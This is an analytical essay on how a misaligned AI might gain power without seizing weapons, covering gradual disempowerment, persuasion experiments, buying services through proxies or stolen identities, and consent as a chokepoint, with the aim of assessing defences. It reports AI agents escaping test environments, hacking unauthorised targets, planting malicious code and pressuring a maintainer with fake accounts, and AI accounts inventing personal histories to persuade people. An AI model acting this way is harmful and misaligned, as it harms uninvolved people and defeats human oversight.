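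If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, people's influence over companies and governments weakens. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for work that AI will soon do, which makes it easier for companies to choose AI the next time. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and more on those companies.

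Voters could in theory use the state to protect their economic position. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's economic and political losses would reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that profit on changing policy and public opinion.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide much less. If human incomes doubled while the whole economy grew twentyfold, people would go from receiving all the income to receiving a tenth of it, and most of the economy would be producing things for somebody or something else. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can't afford basic necessities.

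This could happen without the loss of any asset on a list of critical infrastructure. The power stations and ports might work better than before. Selective defence has nothing to block, because there is no attacker trying to complete a sequence of steps. Making each AI do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent it either, since every owner could have a good reason to replace a few more people.

This process differs from a misaligned AI gaining decisive power, because control might end up spread among many systems with no common goal. But it could make a later takeover much easier. Fewer people would be in a position to refuse an AI that sought power, and some AI systems might by then, in the paper's words, "effectively own themselves".

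The argument is weaker as a prediction than as a warning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Millions of people losing their jobs would still have votes for some time, and might use them to slow AI or to tax and share its profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such efforts to meet growing resistance, but they don't show that the resistance would succeed. They do say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

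### Persuasion

An AI without authority could try to talk people into giving it some. Recent experiments suggest that AI is already better at this than skilled humans, at least when people agree to listen.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

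| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

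The AI and the human persuaders were equally persuasive only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The AI was more persuasive when it made more claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell them apart.

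In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

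#### People who haven't agreed to listen

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

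Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

Elections offer some support for this. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the economist's evidence includes a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted would stay engaged that long.

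Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts AI's real-world persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. He considers the donation experiment weak evidence because so little money was at stake. But he describes a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. Some of those accounts invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that it will be hard to turn this ability into real influence.

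#### A few important people

Most of this evidence is about changing many people's minds slightly. A misaligned AI might need to persuade only a few people. In AI 2027, for example, the committee's vote depends on two people. The persuasion might also need to last only until they had signed something, so an effect that vanished after five months could be enough.

An AI adviser would also have more opportunities to influence its users than the covert chatbot, which could do so only when a user mentioned a particular economic policy. Some users may rarely have done that. Officials who use an AI every day will ask it directly for advice on budgets, weapons and rival countries, and perhaps on how much authority to give AI.

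On the other hand, officials have more to lose than survey participants, and they have colleagues who can argue with them. Nobody has run an experiment like these on people who control an army or a data centre, so we can't infer much from the 5-point lead over debaters about how often such people would give in.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intention to persuade them and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 policy issues, while a label alone had little effect. But the card relies on instructions that somebody wrote, and if a misaligned AI had developed its own goal during training, those instructions might look innocent.

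### Money and hired help

Persuasion can work without deception. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to make it worth their while and show them why. A very capable AI could be unusually good at finding deals that benefit both sides. People might check every claim it made, find them all true, and accept the deal.

With enough money, an AI could rent computers, order equipment, pay laboratories and factories for routine work, hire lobbyists and buy companies. Many of these are ordinary services. In AI 2027, people who have lost their jobs rush to build robot factories for high pay, knowing that their manager is the AI that instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

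An AI generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it would need a person or company to do so. There are three broad ways to get one:

- Its owner gives it a budget and lets it spend in the company's name.
- It pays or persuades somebody to act for it, openly or with a false explanation.
- It uses stolen or invented identities, and perhaps stolen money.

Identity checks are most useful against the last of these. Banks and some cloud companies ask customers to prove who they are, which was still an obstacle for AI agents in early 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues expect verification to become stricter as AI improves, which would also limit how many people an AI could try to persuade.

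Identity checks work better when there are fewer sellers. Suppose each seller independently catches 90% of false identities. An AI that needs one small server and tries 50 sellers has a 99.5% chance that at least one accepts it. If it needs something that only five companies sell, its chance is about 41%, and every failed attempt may lead to a report. Checks could help protect a chokepoint in the supply of specialised equipment, but they won't keep an AI from buying everyday goods.

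Hiring a real person gets around most of these checks, because the passport and bank account are genuine. A seller would have to find out who was making the decisions, which is much harder. But a paid helper might become suspicious and talk, and an AI that hired hundreds of people would run that risk with each one.

Identity checks would find nothing false if the owner has already given the AI a budget, because the customer really is a well-known company that its bank has dealt with for years. A spending limit or a human signature on large orders would do more, provided the signer understood what the order was for.

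Large sums are also harder to hide than small ones. If one copy of an AI cost $10 an hour to run, a thousand copies would cost almost $88 million a year, and the AI would need customers or victims who could supply that much. If each copy earned $15 an hour, the profit from every two copies could pay for a third, so the operation could grow quickly while there was enough work and hardware. At some point, a bank, tax office or supplier would probably start asking about the operation.

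### Systems on nobody's list

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked systems they had no permission to attack, Reuters reported in December. The targets of that year's incidents included an AI-hosting company and an open-source software project.

The agents in these incidents attacked real targets while apparently trying to complete tasks that testers had set. None of the incidents was a bid for power.

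The UK AI Security Institute described the open-source case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted.

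Researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test. It attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

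National lists would probably have done little to protect either an AI-hosting company or an open-source project. The company falls within the US information technology sector, but that alone brings few duties. It might also be on one of the shorter, secret lists. An open-source project is less likely to be listed, because it may have no company behind it for a government to designate.

Yet both the hosting company and the open-source project could be useful to an AI that did want power. The hosting company has computers that can run AI models, and many customers who trust it. The open-source project can carry malicious code into every product that uses it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing would help with flaws in a project like this, but fixing every existing flaw wouldn't stop an AI from trying to influence the person who decides which code to accept, as the agent in the British test did.

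Lists based on adversaries' past behaviour would probably miss such targets, because the agents apparently chose whatever would help with their current task.

### Consent as a chokepoint

People who favour selective defence can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that these routes are slow and visible compared with seizing a weapon, and that many of them depend on people's consent. Consent might then itself be a chokepoint that defenders could hold without being better at hacking than the AI.

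A slow route to power helps defenders only if they use the time. In AI 2027, about three months pass between the first serious evidence against Agent-4 and the point where humans have probably lost their chance to stop it. That is plenty of time to switch off a data centre, but it may not be enough to agree on whether to do so. Gradual disempowerment would give people more time but less indication of when they had to act.

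Anyone can see these routes being taken, as when an army buys AI, but it is harder to tell what that means. In the scenario, a whistleblower gives the safety team's warning to a newspaper, Congress demands answers and foreign leaders call for a pause, but the evidence also fits a more comfortable explanation. Economic growth could similarly hide a loss of influence, because people who are getting richer have less reason to ask who is making the decisions.

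The AI may not need much effort to persuade people to deploy it widely. One summary of the scenario in AI 2027 describes wide deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways". Companies and armies have good reason to use a system that does better work for less money, and their rivals will use it if they don't.

Consent is easier to guard when fewer parties can give it. Only a government can give an AI command of its armed forces, so a firm refusal closes that route in that country. But thousands of companies can each decide to let AI run their business. If ten competitors each independently have a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%, and it falls further if those who refuse start losing customers to those who don't. A law that bound all ten would replace ten decisions with one and give defenders something more like a chokepoint. They would then have to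 protect the law from lobbying, including lobbying by AI.

Consent also means much less if people can't withdraw it. Suppose an army lets AI plan its supplies and keeps the right to stop at any time. After five years, most of the officers who used to do the work have left, and stopping would leave units short of fuel. The army still has the right to stop, but commanders will look for reasons not to use it. To keep that option practical, the army would have to go on training people for work that AI does better, and sometimes make them do it without AI. The limits on permissions in the *Loss of Control Playbook* would need the same kind of upkeep.

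People who give consent, such as those who approve dangerous actions, need some information that doesn't come from the AI. Davidson's idea of comparing an AI's proposals with a list from human experts is a modest outside check that a company could try now. It would become harder to use as AI moved further ahead of the experts, because a proposal they didn't understand might be sabotage or might just be better than theirs.
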